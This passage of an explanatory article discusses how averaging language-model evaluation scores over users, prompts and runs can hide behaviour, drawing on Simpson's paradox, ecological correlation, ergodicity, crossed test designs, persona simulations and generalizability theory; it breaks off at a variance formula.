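# When averaging over users or prompts makes a behaviour look like a fixed property of an AI model

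## What an average over users or prompts discards

People often describe language models by traits, as they would a person, saying that one leans left or that another refuses too many harmless requests. These descriptions usually start from an average. A researcher puts many questions to a model, or collects many users' conversations with it, then scores each answer and reports the mean.

A mean over users or prompts describes the model together with the people and questions in the test. Attributing it to the model alone can be a mistake, because a language model's answers depend on who asks and how. Two models can have the same mean yet differ in how they treat every user, and the same model can have quite different means in the same week because different people used it. Sociologists, statisticians and psychologists encountered this problem decades ago in data about people, and most of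 what they worked out also applies to language models.

### Scores, profiles and means

A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of its input, and the software then draws one. Each input therefore has a distribution of possible answers, and someone who sends the same input ten times may get several different replies. These differences are called run-to-run variation.

The input has two parts. The prompt is the question or task. The user context is everything the model receives about who is asking, including any stated identity, earlier messages, stored memory and writing style. The score of model m with user context u on prompt p in run r is s(m, u, p, r). This is a unit-level score, meaning the result for one user, one prompt and one run before any averaging. It can be any number a grader can assign, such as 1 if the answer states view A and 0 if it does not.

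Averaging over repeated runs gives s(m, u, p), the score to expect from that user and that prompt. The whole table of these expected scores, with a row for each user context and a column for each prompt, is the model's response profile. The population mean reduces the table to one number:

M(m) = Σ w(u, p) · s(m, u, p)

Here w(u, p) is the share of each pairing of user u and prompt p in the population. The shares add up to 1 and together make up the mix, which describes the users and their prompts, not the model.

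Suppose a model states view A to 90% of the users who hold A and to 20% of the users who hold the opposing view B. If 60% of users hold A, the mean is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 20 = 62%, and the model could fairly be described as leaning A. If 30% hold A, the mean is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 20 = 41%, and the same model, unchanged, now appears to lean B. For a share q of users who hold A, the mean is 20 + 70q per cent, which passes 50% when q is about 43%, so the model's apparent leaning depends on the mix of users.

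Nor can anyone work backwards from the mean to the profile. Four very different models all score 62% with the first audience:

| Model | States A to A-holders | States A to B-holders | Mean with 60% A-holders | Mean with 30% A-holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats everyone alike | 62% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Tends to agree with the user | 90% | 20% | 62% | 41% |
| Agrees almost always | 100% | 5% | 62% | 33.5% |
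| Tends to contradict the user | 40% | 95% | 62% | 78.5% |

The 90% is also an average. It could mean that nine in ten A-holders always hear A and the tenth never does, or that every A-holder hears A in nine runs out of ten. *Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* similarly distinguishes a population in which 20% of people smoke from one in which everyone smokes for 20% of their life.

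In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist W. S. Robinson used the 1930 United States census to give the classic demonstration that group figures do not determine what happens inside the groups. Among individuals, 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate, against 3.1% of the native-born, a correlation of .118. Across the country's nine census divisions, however, the correlation between the percentage foreign-born and the percentage illiterate was −.619, so divisions with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. This can happen when immigrants settle mainly where native-born literacy is high. The correlation between race and illiteracy stayed positive but rose from .203 among individuals to .773 across states and .946 across the nine divisions.

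Robinson's explanation uses a two-by-two table. New England had 76,000 Black residents aged ten or over and 244,000 illiterate residents of that age. A correlation between regional percentages uses only those two totals from the table. Of the Black residents, 4,000 were illiterate, but the totals would be the same if none or all 76,000 had been. A study that compares a model's mean answer in each country with that country's average opinion uses data of the same form, so it doesn't show whether the model gives any particular user the answer that user would favour.

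### Four ways an average misleads

Opposite effects on different users or prompts can cancel out, leaving an average near zero. Suppose a new instruction raises a model's accuracy by 20 points on half the prompts and lowers it by 20 points on the other half. The mean change is zero, even though the instruction changed accuracy on every prompt.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, illustrates this by comparing two summaries. The net change is the mean of the changes on each test item. Item instability, which Zhang and colleagues introduced the same year, is the mean size of those changes, ignoring their signs. For the instruction just described, the net change is 0 and the instability is 0.20. Reynolds also gives figures from a real experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the median net change,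 ignoring its direction, was 0.0068 (about 0.7 percentage points), and the median instability was 0.0678 (about 6.8 percentage points).

The 32 pairings share test items and related models, and Reynolds counts them as one dataset, not as 32 replications. Instability is measured as the size of a change, which cannot be negative, so chance differences between runs raise it even on items that the extra text did not affect. Part of the seven points may be due to chance, and repeated runs would be needed to find out how much.

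A different problem arises when every input in a test shares some feature. Suppose a questionnaire always lists option A first, and the model picks A 80% of the time. The model might prefer A, or it might tend to pick the first option. More questions in the same format would make the 80% estimate more precise but wouldn't distinguish between these explanations. Within the test, the effect of this shared context can't be separated from the model's own tendency. The shared feature can also be the absence of something. For example, the asker in an opinion questionnaire may never state an identity, and measuring how much that matters requires an experiment that varies the asker's stated identity.

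Reynolds traces the difficulty to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green, but also the odd hypothesis that they are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Only an emerald first examined after that date can show which is right. A high score on a legal benchmark likewise fits both "legal reasoning" and "answering legal questions that come with the relevant text attached". The two descriptions predict different results when a lawyer asks the model to find the current law itself.

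Whenever scores differ between kinds of user or prompt, the average depends on the mix, as it did in the two-group example. Suppose an automatic filter misjudges 2% of English messages and 12% of Swahili ones. Its overall error rate is 3% if a tenth of the messages are in Swahili and 7% if half are.

Comparisons between two averages are more treacherous, since each side may have its own mix. The statistician E. H. Simpson (1951), in *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables*, invented a small set of data to show how. Read as 52 patients, his figures are these:

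| | Survived without treatment | Survived with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 4 of 7 (57%) | 8 of 13 (62%) |
| Women | 2 of 5 (40%) | 12 of 27 (44%) |
| Everyone | 6 of 12 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

Treated patients survived more often than untreated patients among both men and women, but the survival rates are equal in the pooled data. This is because women survived less often than men and make up 27 of the 40 treated patients but only 5 of the 12 untreated ones. Simpson thought it absurd to dismiss the treatment as worthless when it benefits both sexes.

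Earlier in the same paper he had applied these numbers to a pack of cards that a baby had played with, sorting the cards by whether they were red or black, court or plain, and dirty or clean. Red cards are more often plain than black cards are, both among the dirty cards and among the clean ones, but in the whole pack colour and rank are unrelated, and here the pooled table gives the sensible answer. The arithmetic is identical in both stories, so the decision to pool has to depend on how the groups came about. The baby liked red cards and court cards, so the dirt was a consequence of what was on the card, whereas the treatment did not affect anyone's sex. Splitting a model's scores by the user's first language is like splitting patients by sex, but splitting them by whether the user later complained is more like splitting the cards by dirt, because the complaint may be a result of the answer.

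Pooling the groups removes the association in Simpson's example, and in other data it reverses the association. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* describes a 1934 example in which the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel compared tuberculosis death rates in Richmond and New York. Black residents and white residents each had a lower death rate in Richmond, yet the overall rate was higher there. The ranking of two AI models can reverse in the same way when their results are pooled.

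With some metrics, the model's own behaviour partly determines how much weight each group gets. Accuracy is a plain average of unit-level scores, but precision, the share of a model's alarms that are correct, is a ratio of two totals. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows that such a ratio generally differs from the mean of the separate ratios. Suppose the filter flags 90 English messages, 81 of them correctly, and 10 Swahili messages, 2 of them correctly. Its overall precision is 83%, while the mean of its two precision rates, 90% and 20%, is 55%. English gets nine times the weight of Swahili in the 83% because the filter raised nine times as many alarms there. A filter that raised alarms in different proportions would give the two languages different weights on the same messages.

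The mean of several curves can also have a shape that none of them has. Suppose a model learns ten tasks during training, one each week, and goes from never solving each task to always solving it overnight. Its mean success rate rises by ten percentage points a week for ten weeks, although the model did not improve gradually at any task. With the right spread of individual curves, the mean can even follow a power law when no single task does.

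### What someone may want to conclude from a mean

How much the discarded information matters depends on the conclusion someone draws from the average. Someone who quotes a figure such as 62% may be making any of four claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean claim | The average over a named population is about 62% | A sample that matches the population, stated weights, a margin of error |
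| Typical-case claim | Most single users or prompts will get this result | Unit-level scores from repeated runs, and a count of the units that show the result |
| Invariance claim | The behaviour stays the same when the user or prompt changes | Paired tests that change one thing at a time, with a limit set beforehand on how large a difference is negligible |
| Mechanism claim | One internal structure produces the behaviour across inputs | Interventions on that structure, with the effect checked input by input |

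In the two-group model, where 60% of users hold A, the mean claim is true. The claim that most users hear A is also true, but it is a poor guide for B-holders, four in five of whom hear B. The invariance claim is false. As a mechanism, an inner preference for A explains these numbers poorly. A disposition to agree with the user explains most of them and also predicts the fall to 41%. It doesn't explain the slight tilt towards A, since the model agrees with 90% of A-holders and 80% of B-holders.

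Researchers often treat a claim about the mean as a claim about the typical case without noticing, but if scores fall into two clusters, the mean may not describe anyone. Speelman and McGann (2020), in *Statements About the Pervasiveness of Behavior Require Data*, object to this habit in psychology and propose looking at the range of individual behaviour to see how pervasive an effect is. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* describes an example. People with mood disorders have, on average, higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol, but this does not mean that most people have more cortisol when their mood is worse. A study that followed 30 people individually found that the link between mood and cortisol differed greatly from person to person.

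A true claim that a model's behaviour is invariant does not show that the behaviour is good. Reynolds constructs two sets of 100 test items whose scores stay the same when the conditions change. In one set, ten items have an expected loss of .80 under both conditions. Every measure of change is zero in both sets, so these measures cannot distinguish a persistent serious error from consistently good performance.

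An average pattern can mislead about the mechanism behind it. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, point out that people who type faster usually make fewer errors, because good typists are both quick and accurate. But a person forced to type faster makes more errors. Data on a model's answers could mislead in the same way. Longer answers might contain more mistakes on average because hard questions lead to both, even if asking for more detail reduces the mistakes on any given question.

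### From the population to one user

The psychologist Peter Molenaar turned this gap into a general argument in *A manifesto on Psychology as idiographic science* (2004), where "idiographic" means concerned with single cases. *Ergodicity in psychology* (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025) quotes the manifesto's central complaint: "What is lacking is the scientific study of the individual". Psychologists mostly measure many people once or a few times and pool the results, which treats the people as interchangeable draws from one source. They then use the results to explain what goes on inside a person over time.

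Molenaar (2015), in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, restates when results about variation among people also hold for variation within one person. The process must be ergodic, which here means that the variation among many people at one moment has the same structure as the variation within one person over time. For normally distributed data, the process must be stationary, with a constant average level, no cycles, and dependence between two moments that varies only with the time between them. It must also be homogeneous, meaning that every person follows exactly the same dynamic model. Molenaar concludes that if either condition fails, there is no lawful relation between results about variation among people and results about variation within one person.

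Hamaker and Schuurman illustrate the failure with an imaginary diary study in which every participant feels less anxious after a drink, by the same amount. Yet in a survey on a single evening, the people who drank more are more anxious, because people differ in how much they usually drink and how anxious they usually are. Real data have shown milder versions. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes a 2018 comparison by Fisher and colleagues across six samples, in which the variance within individuals was up to four times the variance in the group. Fear and avoidance always correlated positively between people, but the correlations within people varied and were negative for a small portion of them.

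Molenaar pictures psychological data as a box with axes for persons, variables and occasions. For a language model, the axes would be user contexts, prompts and runs. The analogy is imperfect because each of Molenaar's persons has their own dynamic, whereas a model's users all talk to the same program, which responds differently to different input. The question of stationarity roughly carries over, since a company may update the model and a stored memory may grow. Unlike a psychologist, a tester can restart the program from the same state and ask the same question again, or change one word about the asker and leave the rest alone. Unit-level evidence is therefore much easier to get from a model than from a person, so there is less reason to omit it.

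Group data are still useful. Borsboom and Haslbeck accept that Molenaar's argument limits direct statistical inference, but not that it prevents learning from groups. Scientists established that smoking causes cancer largely by comparing people with one another. A group pattern rules out any theory that could not produce it. This constraint is loose in the two-group example, where a mean of 62% with 60% A-holders rules out every model that states A to fewer than about 37% of A-holders, because the mean would fall short of 62% even if all B-holders heard A.

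### When the mean is the right target

Sometimes the total is what someone needs to know. An operator runs the filter on a million messages a month, a tenth of them in Swahili, and wants to know how many mistakes the staff will have to correct. With an overall error rate of 3%, they will have to correct 30,000. The total is the same whether or not the mistakes cluster in one language, so the operator could have estimated this number from a random sample of the traffic without recording languages.

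The figure is accurate as long as the sample resembles the traffic. If Swahili grows to half of the messages, the staff will face 70,000 mistakes, and an operator who kept only the overall rate could not have predicted this. The calculation also assumes that every mistake matters equally. The total is the same whether a thousand errors are spread over a thousand people or all affect one person, but for many purposes the two cases are not equivalent.

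Deciding whether to use a model for one kind of request requires a score for that kind of request. Reynolds gives a made-up example of a law firm testing an AI research assistant. The firm will tolerate defects in up to 3% of memos after a lawyer has reviewed them. The test finds defects in 1 of 200 memos on termination clauses and 18 of 200 on reasonable notice periods. The pooled rate is 4.75%, so a firm that looked only at that number would reject the tool for both kinds of work. Scored separately, the tool passes on termination clauses, where the upper confidence bound is 2.35%, and fails on notice periods, where even the lower bound is 5.90%.

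### What "intrinsic" can mean

Writers on AI often call a tendency "intrinsic" to a model. This can mean that the tendency comes from the trained model rather than its users, or that it appears whoever the user is and whatever the prompt. The distinction matters for the two-group model, whose readiness to agree comes from the model and would persist with a new audience, while its lean towards A would not.

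To test whether a figure is intrinsic to a model, researchers can hold the model fixed, change the population of users or prompts, and see whether the figure changes by more than chance would explain. If it does, the figure is not intrinsic to the model, however carefully someone measured it. A stable figure is weaker evidence, because the two populations may happen to be similar in whatever way affects the figure.

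One could object that no property of a language model would count as intrinsic under this test. Every output depends on an input, so for any behaviour someone could find a population that changes the figure.

The objection is right that a single average isn't a fixed property of a model, but the model's response profile can be. Water boils at 100 °C at sea level and at about 93 °C on a mountain 2,000 metres high. The curve that relates its boiling point to pressure is a property of water, and 100 °C is one point on that curve. Similarly, the rates of 90% for A-holders and 20% for B-holders are a property of the model because they stay the same when the mix of users changes. The 62% average combines those rates with one particular mix. The dependence on the user may even be the most interesting finding. Borsboom and Haslbeck remark that a failure of invariance can be a phenomenon in itself,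 and they cite the rise in IQ scores from one generation to the next.

Sometimes one number can describe the whole profile. If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent in at least 99% of runs, in every context that a tester tries, then an average over those contexts discards almost no information. But the tester knows this from the scores for each context, since the average would have been much the same if the model had complied every time with one rare kind of user.

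Each figure in a profile is still an average. The 90% for A-holders may vary with their age, their language or the wording of the question. A tester can't keep splitting groups for ever, so they have to stop at the distinctions that the claim requires and say which ones they are. Reynolds proposes reporting five entries with each result: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. The period matters because a finding about one version of a product can't be assumed to hold for the next just because they share a name. With these entries filled in, "the model leans A" becomes a more modest claim: in September, at its default settings, this version gave answer A on fifty policy questions to 90% of the users who had said that they hold A, and to 20% of those who had said that they hold B.

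## Collecting data that keep users, prompts and runs apart

To support a claim about what a model tells A-holders and B-holders on fifty policy questions, a tester needs data in which both groups asked all fifty. Ordinary conversations rarely provide this, because different people ask about different things. Suppose lawyers ask a model only about law, gardeners ask only about plants, and the lawyers get worse answers. The model may give lawyers worse answers because they are lawyers, or it may be less accurate about law, and more conversations of the same kind would not show which. Statisticians call the questions in such data nested within users. In a crossed design, every user asks every question. If lawyers and gardeners both get 70% correct answers on law and 90% on plants, the difference in accuracy comes from the subject.

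### The crossed design

For a language model, the design has four factors: user contexts, prompts, wordings and runs. The tester writes each prompt in several wordings, gives the model every wording under every user context, and repeats each input in fresh sessions. With 20 user contexts, 50 prompts, 3 wordings per prompt and 4 runs of each input, this produces 12,000 answers per model. The tester records each answer in its own row, labelled with its context, prompt, wording and run, so anyone can later average over some factors and not others.

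| Factor | What it costs | What a tester can't find out without it |
|---|---|---|
| User contexts | Writing invented contexts, or recruiting and paying real users | Whether the behaviour depends on who asks |
| Prompts | Writing each one and finding a way to score the answers | Whether the result holds beyond a few questions |
| Wordings | Checking that each version asks for the same thing | Whether the model is reacting to the request or to its phrasing |
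| Runs | Computing time and grading | Whether two answers differ by more than chance |

Each factor multiplies the number of answers needed, so a tester with a smaller budget has to reduce at least one of them. The tester could give each pairing of a context and a prompt just one of the three wordings, picked at random, which cuts the 12,000 answers to 4,000. These data still show how much wording matters on average, but not whether it changes a particular user's answer to a particular prompt. Cutting the four runs to one instead leaves 3,000 answers. The tester could still see an average difference between two users over fifty prompts, but couldn't tell whether a single odd answer was a reaction to that user or chance.

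The order of the calls matters too. If the tester runs all the A-holders one week and all the B-holders the next, and the company updates the model in between, the update will look like a difference between the groups. Shuffling the calls prevents this.

### A field study with 800 users

Most benchmark results come from stateless calls, where the tester sends one question to a model with no memory and no information about the asker. In the crossed design, these calls all count as one user context, the empty one. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, measured how well that context represents those of real users.

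The researchers recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Participants logged into their own accounts, pasted each of 13 prompts into a new chat, and copied the answers into a survey. Nine prompts asked for five recommendations each, such as films, restaurants or college majors. Two others were multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, and the last two came from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgement. The researchers also sent the same prompts many times as stateless calls to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

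For the prompt "What are some companies I might like? Please list five.", stateless calls recommended Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91% of the time, compared with 35% and 37% in real users' sessions. The answers in users' sessions were more varied on all nine recommendation prompts by all three of Wang and colleagues' measures: the number of different options, how often the five most popular ones appeared, and entropy, which rises as the choices spread more evenly. On one MMLU question, users' sessions produced all four possible answers.

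The 93% is therefore accurate for the empty context but doesn't reflect what users see. The 35% is ambiguous in the same way as the 90% for A-holders, because each participant asked only once. A second run per user would resolve the ambiguity. Tesla would appear in both lists for 35% of users if the same people always got it, but for only about 12% (0.35 × 0.35) if everyone had the same chance.

The researchers also tried to reproduce the variety of real sessions with three kinds of simulated user. Before asking the question, they gave the model a random conversation from WildChat (a public collection of real chatbot conversations), the WildChat conversation most similar to the question, or a short profile of an invented person, such as a mayor who wants better public health services. Real sessions varied more than those simulated with either kind of WildChat conversation. The profiles tended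 to produce even more variety than real users did, so invented contexts can overstate it.

In a longer test, they asked each model 514 MMLU questions under ten borrowed conversations and ten profiles. Scores varied more between simulated users than between repeated stateless runs, and Gemini scored lower with every simulated user than in any stateless run. The spread was comparable to the 3.7-point gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. Wang and colleagues conclude that personalisation could completely reorder the ranking. But this would happen only if personalisation affected some models more than others, which they could hardly test with two models. They also report that for 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer under the borrowed conversations that it had not given in ten stateless runs. Ten more stateless runs would also have produced some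 new answers, so an unknown share of the 23% is due to chance.

Both models in the study are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer products may use what they know about a user quite differently. The prompts also made a difference easier to find, because a question about companies "I might like" invites a personal answer and the researchers deliberately picked benchmark questions on which even stateless answers varied. The results show that stateless calls can mislead, but they don't measure how much those calls mislead on a typical question.

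The participants were also a selected group. Of the 1,606 people who began the survey, 50.2% did not finish, many because they didn't want to create an account or log in. ChatGPT users were told to switch memory on and invited to fill in their custom instructions, so some accounts may have been more personalised than usual. Of the 32 usable links to the original chats, four showed earlier conversation, which the survey's instructions had forbidden.

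A chat website also differs from a stateless call even when it has no information about the user. For example, the company may add hidden instructions or use different settings. Part of the drop from 93% to 35% may therefore come from the website itself. Repeated runs on the same website from a new account with memory off would show how much.

### How the choice of prompts can decide a conclusion

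A dispute about whether language models all give the same answers shows what happens when a study doesn't vary how each question is worded. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue that models repeat themselves and one another on open-ended questions, and that this could narrow human thought in the long run. They collected about 26,000 open-ended queries from real chats, chose 100 of them, and drew 50 answers to each from more than 70 models.

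They compared answers by turning each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar wording and meaning close together. Identical texts have a similarity of 1 and unrelated ones a similarity near 0. For 79% of the combinations of model and query, the average similarity among the model's 50 answers was above 0.8. Random pairs of answers to different queries scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. In their best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported that the 1,250 answers formed two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a small one around "time is a weaver".

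Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the example, the baseline and the remedy. They asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time and eleven other topics, 50 times each, and had a language model label the imagery in every answer about time. A river appeared in 80.5% of these answers and a weaver in 13.6%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket. Many other images appeared less often. They then labelled 2,150 answers that the original team had collected from 43 models, and found a river in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. The answers about time were also among the least varied across the twelve topics, so the example favoured the original argument.

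They object that the baseline uses answers to different queries, which share no topic, so any two sensible answers to the same query will look similar by comparison. A fairer baseline uses pairs of answers to the same query that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. In the original data, 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. By this measure, models do converge, two to three times as often as the fairer baseline would predict, but the effect is much smaller than the first baseline suggested.

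Another of the original measures has the same weakness. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to a query came from about eight different models on average. That number would be one if the models were completely distinct, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if they were completely interchangeable. Nobody has established what number to expect from 25 models with ordinary diversity.

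When the sampling method meant to increase variety failed to remove the repetition, Jiang and colleagues wrote that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level". Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this method had never been shown to increase variety, and that rewording the request is another option that needs no retraining. They tested six phrasings on all twelve topics and all 15 models, with 50 runs each. This design crosses everything except user contexts. One phrasing was the plain request. Three others asked for a creative metaphor, a metaphor without clichés, or a metaphor from an unexpected domain. Of the remaining two, one told the model that it was a poet, and the other told it to avoid what most models would write.

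All five rewordings made the embeddings more varied. With the poet instruction, a measure of how many independent directions the answers vary in rose from 13.8 to 44.8. The effect on ideas was less clear. Among answers the labelling model could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings, but the share of answers it could not classify rose from 20% to around 40%. The effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight, rose from 3.34 to at most 3.99, and this change was not statistically significant. The study did not measure whether the more varied answers were good.

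Asking for a metaphor "that avoids clichés" is also a different request from asking for a metaphor. The experiment shows that the models can produce other images, so "models have only two ideas about time" is false. But people who type the plain request may still not see those images unless the company rewrites their prompts, which Schaeffer and colleagues point out it could do. The rewordings covered only metaphors, while the original 100 queries were much broader, and Jiang and colleagues report that paraphrases of the same query could produce word-for-word overlaps.

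Both teams agree that a plain request yields highly concentrated answers, and the newer models matched the older ones, with an average similarity of 0.805 within each model. The two-cluster description and the argument that only retraining can help no longer hold. We still don't know whether models are narrower than people, because neither team has comparable human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set, but suspected that language models had written most of it. Both datasets also lack user contexts. In the field study, real sessions gave more varied answers than stateless calls, so users as a group may see less repetition than either team measured.

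### Real users and simulated ones

Wang and colleagues recommend adding simulated users to benchmarks. The practical case is strong, since a simulated user costs very little and can answer 514 questions, while half of their human recruits completed fewer than 13.

The term covers two different methods. In the field study, the researchers put an invented context before a question and scored the model's answer. That answer is real behaviour of the model under test, and the main risk is that actual users have different contexts. In other studies, a language model plays the user and the researchers treat its replies or ratings as data about people, so the results depend much more heavily on the simulation.

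Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Illusion of Intervention* how a simulated user can change between conditions, even in an experiment that copies a randomised trial. An instruction such as "you are a 30-year-old man" leaves most of the person unspecified, and the model infers the rest from the conversation. Suppose the model plays this man in conversations with two health-coaching programs. One program discusses exercise in technical terms, so the model replies as a serious athlete might. The other keeps to generalities, so the model replies as someone less sporty. The ratings of the two programs then come from what are effectively two different people. Lin and colleagues call this user drift.

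In a real trial, random assignment gives both programs the same mix of people. If P(x) is the share of people of type x, and Y(a, x) is their average rating of program a, then

mean rating of a in a real trial = Σ P(x) · Y(a, x)

mean rating of a in the simulation = Σ P(x | a) · Y(a, x)

The weights in the simulation depend on the program. Suppose the two programs are equally good, and athletes rate either one at 6 out of 10 while inactive men rate either one at 8. A real trial with equal numbers of athletes and inactive men in each program gives both a mean rating of 7. If the simulated man becomes an athlete in 80% of the technical conversations and 20% of the general ones, the mean ratings are 6.4 and 7.6, and the 1.2-point gap comes entirely from the different proportions of athletes.

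To detect drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated users about something the program could not have changed, such as their race. If the answers differ between the two programs by more than chance, the populations differ. They found such differences in several major families of models. To reduce the drift, they ask the simulated users for missing details, pick one of the replies at random, and write it into the persona for both programs. This can substantially reduce the bias when the details are relevant to both the program and the rating. Less relevant details helped inconsistently and sometimes made the bias worse. The check also depends on which trait is chosen, because populations that match on one trait may still differ on another.

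*LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking* (Kang, 2025) gives two conditions for replacing people with personas when the goal is only to compare products, not to learn about individuals. The method that a company is using to improve its product must receive only an aggregate score, never the individual responses, and the score must depend only on the product submitted, not on who or what produced it. Kang proves that, for the method, the replacement is equivalent to an ordinary change of audience, such as moving a test from New York to Jakarta, if and only if both conditions hold. The tester can still store every individual response without passing any to the method.

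This guarantee is weaker than it may sound. Kang does not claim that personas and people will give the same scores, any more than New York and Jakarta would. The coaching example satisfies both conditions, because each program's score depends only on the program, yet the simulation ranks one of two equally good programs above the other. Personas may be useful for sorting through many early versions quickly, but testing with people is still necessary to find out whether the version that scores best with personas also scores best with people.

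Personas are even less reliable for predicting how a particular person will respond. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) examined four datasets that pair real people's survey answers with a model's predictions of them. In all four, the model was less accurate than a rule that ignores the person and predicts the average answer other participants gave to the question. The difference was 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then subtracted each question's average from both the answers and the predictions, to test how well the model predicted who would be above or below average. The predictions explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of this remaining variation.

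Some of that variation is unpredictable, since people do not always answer the same way twice. In one dataset, about 2,000 participants answered the same 49 questions on two occasions roughly four weeks apart. Of the variation in their answers, 61% was stable, and the model's predictions explained 5.3%. Most of the stable part came from how a particular person responds to a particular question, and hardly any from a general tendency to answer high or low. A participant's own earlier answer recovered 58% of the question-specific part, and the model recovered 10%. If participants had answered only once, the researchers could not have told directly how much of the model's failure was due to noise in the human answers. When the subject is a language model, repeated runs likewise help separate stable variation from noise.

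An average had hidden this failure before. Toubia and colleagues built simulated versions of these participants and found that the simulations' accuracy was close to the participants' own consistency. Peng and colleagues tested the same simulations on new questions and found that they distinguished poorly between individuals. Ahn and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the scores used. On the accuracy measure, the model reaches 89.0% of the participants' consistency, less than the 92.6% reached by predicting the average answer.

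Giving the model more information about each person has helped less than one might expect. Peng and colleagues, cited in *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), found an accuracy of 0.748 with personas built from answers to more than 500 questions, compared with 0.746 with demographic details alone. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that a free-text description of the person improved agreement with human data for some models and worsened it for others. The kind of information may matter, since Park and colleagues (2024) got better results with two-hour interviews than with demographics.

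A sensible compromise for testing a model's own behaviour is to run the full crossed design with invented contexts and a small part of it with real users. If results from the real sessions fall outside the range that the invented contexts produced, the invented contexts need work. Wang and colleagues offer their field data for this purpose.

### What to record and publish

Each row should hold the exact input, the labels for context, prompt, wording and run, the model version, the date, the settings, the interface, the full answer, the score and the grader. With the full answer, someone can score it another way later. Schaeffer and colleagues could count rivers and weavers in the original team's data only because it included the text and not just a table of similarities. The date and version matter because companies withdraw models. Two of the 15 models were withdrawn between the main experiment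 and a follow-up check on wording, so nobody can collect their answers again. The record should also include refusals, blank replies and participants who gave up.

In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (*Science*, 2023), Burnell and colleagues called for researchers to publish such instance-level results along with averages. For example, the top two models on the leaderboard that Wang and colleagues mention scored 80.9% and 80.3% on the 514 MMLU questions, a difference of about three questions. Those averages don't show how often one model was right where the other was wrong. It could be on only 3 questions, or on nearly 200 if the models never missed the same one. A three-question lead is much more likely to be due to chance in the second case. The averages also don't show whether the lead comes from one subject, whether it would survive a different mix of questions, or whether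 it depends on a few questions with wrong answer keys.

Much of the evidence in this section exists because someone released individual results. Ahn and colleagues could test the simple averaging rule because earlier teams had published predictions for each person in three of the four datasets and had released the model itself for the fourth. The original team privately gave Schaeffer and colleagues answers from 43 models, but these were not the 25 models behind the two-cluster picture, so that picture has not been checked against its own data.

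There are reasons to withhold some data. A chatbot's memory of a real user can contain health problems, names and employers. Wang and colleagues made sharing it optional, paid a small bonus to those who shared it, and published anonymised data. They also ask companies to give researchers anonymised profiles, or synthetic ones that resemble their real users. Benchmark owners may worry that published questions will end up in training data, but they can still release every score with an identifier for its question. Others can then weight the questions differently and compare two models question by question, though they can't look for faulty questions.

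## Separating real differences between users or prompts from chance

Even in a crossed design, a model's scores for two users will almost never match exactly. Part of the gap may come from how the model treats those users, but run-to-run variation would produce a gap even if the user had no effect on the model's behaviour. Before saying that a model treats two users differently, a tester needs to know how large a gap chance alone would produce.

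### Dividing the variation into parts

The standard tool is generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 and Robert Brennan covered in a 2001 textbook. It comes from educational testing, where an essay mark depends on the pupil, the topic and the marker, and examiners want to know how much each contributes. For language models, each score becomes a sum:

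score = overall mean + model + user + prompt + (model × user) + (model × prompt) + (user × prompt) + residual

Every term after the overall mean is a deviation in points. The model term is one model's average minus the average of all the models. The user term is negative for someone who gets poor answers from every model, perhaps because they write unclearly, and the prompt term is negative for a hard prompt. The model × user term is an interaction, which measures how much better or worse a model suits a user than their two averages predict. The residual contains run-to-run variation and any three-way interaction between model, user and prompt.

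The variance of a term is the average of its squared deviations. If the terms are independent, their variances add up to the total variance, so each is a share of the total. Suppose a tester scores models from 0 to 100 and finds these components:

| Component | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 4 | 2 points |
| Model × user | 9 | 3 points |
| Model × prompt | 16 | 4 points |
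| Residual | 36 | 6 points |

The table omits the user, prompt and user × prompt terms. These raise or lower every model's score equally, so they cancel when a tester compares models on the same users and prompts. They would matter for a claim about a single model's score, such as "it answers 62% of questions correctly". This example has no three-way interaction, so the residual is all run-to-run variation.

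Averaging reduces the unwanted parts. A mean over ten users, for instance, contains only a tenth of the model × user variance. With n_u users, n_p prompts and n_r runs of each input, the variance that remains is the relative error variance:

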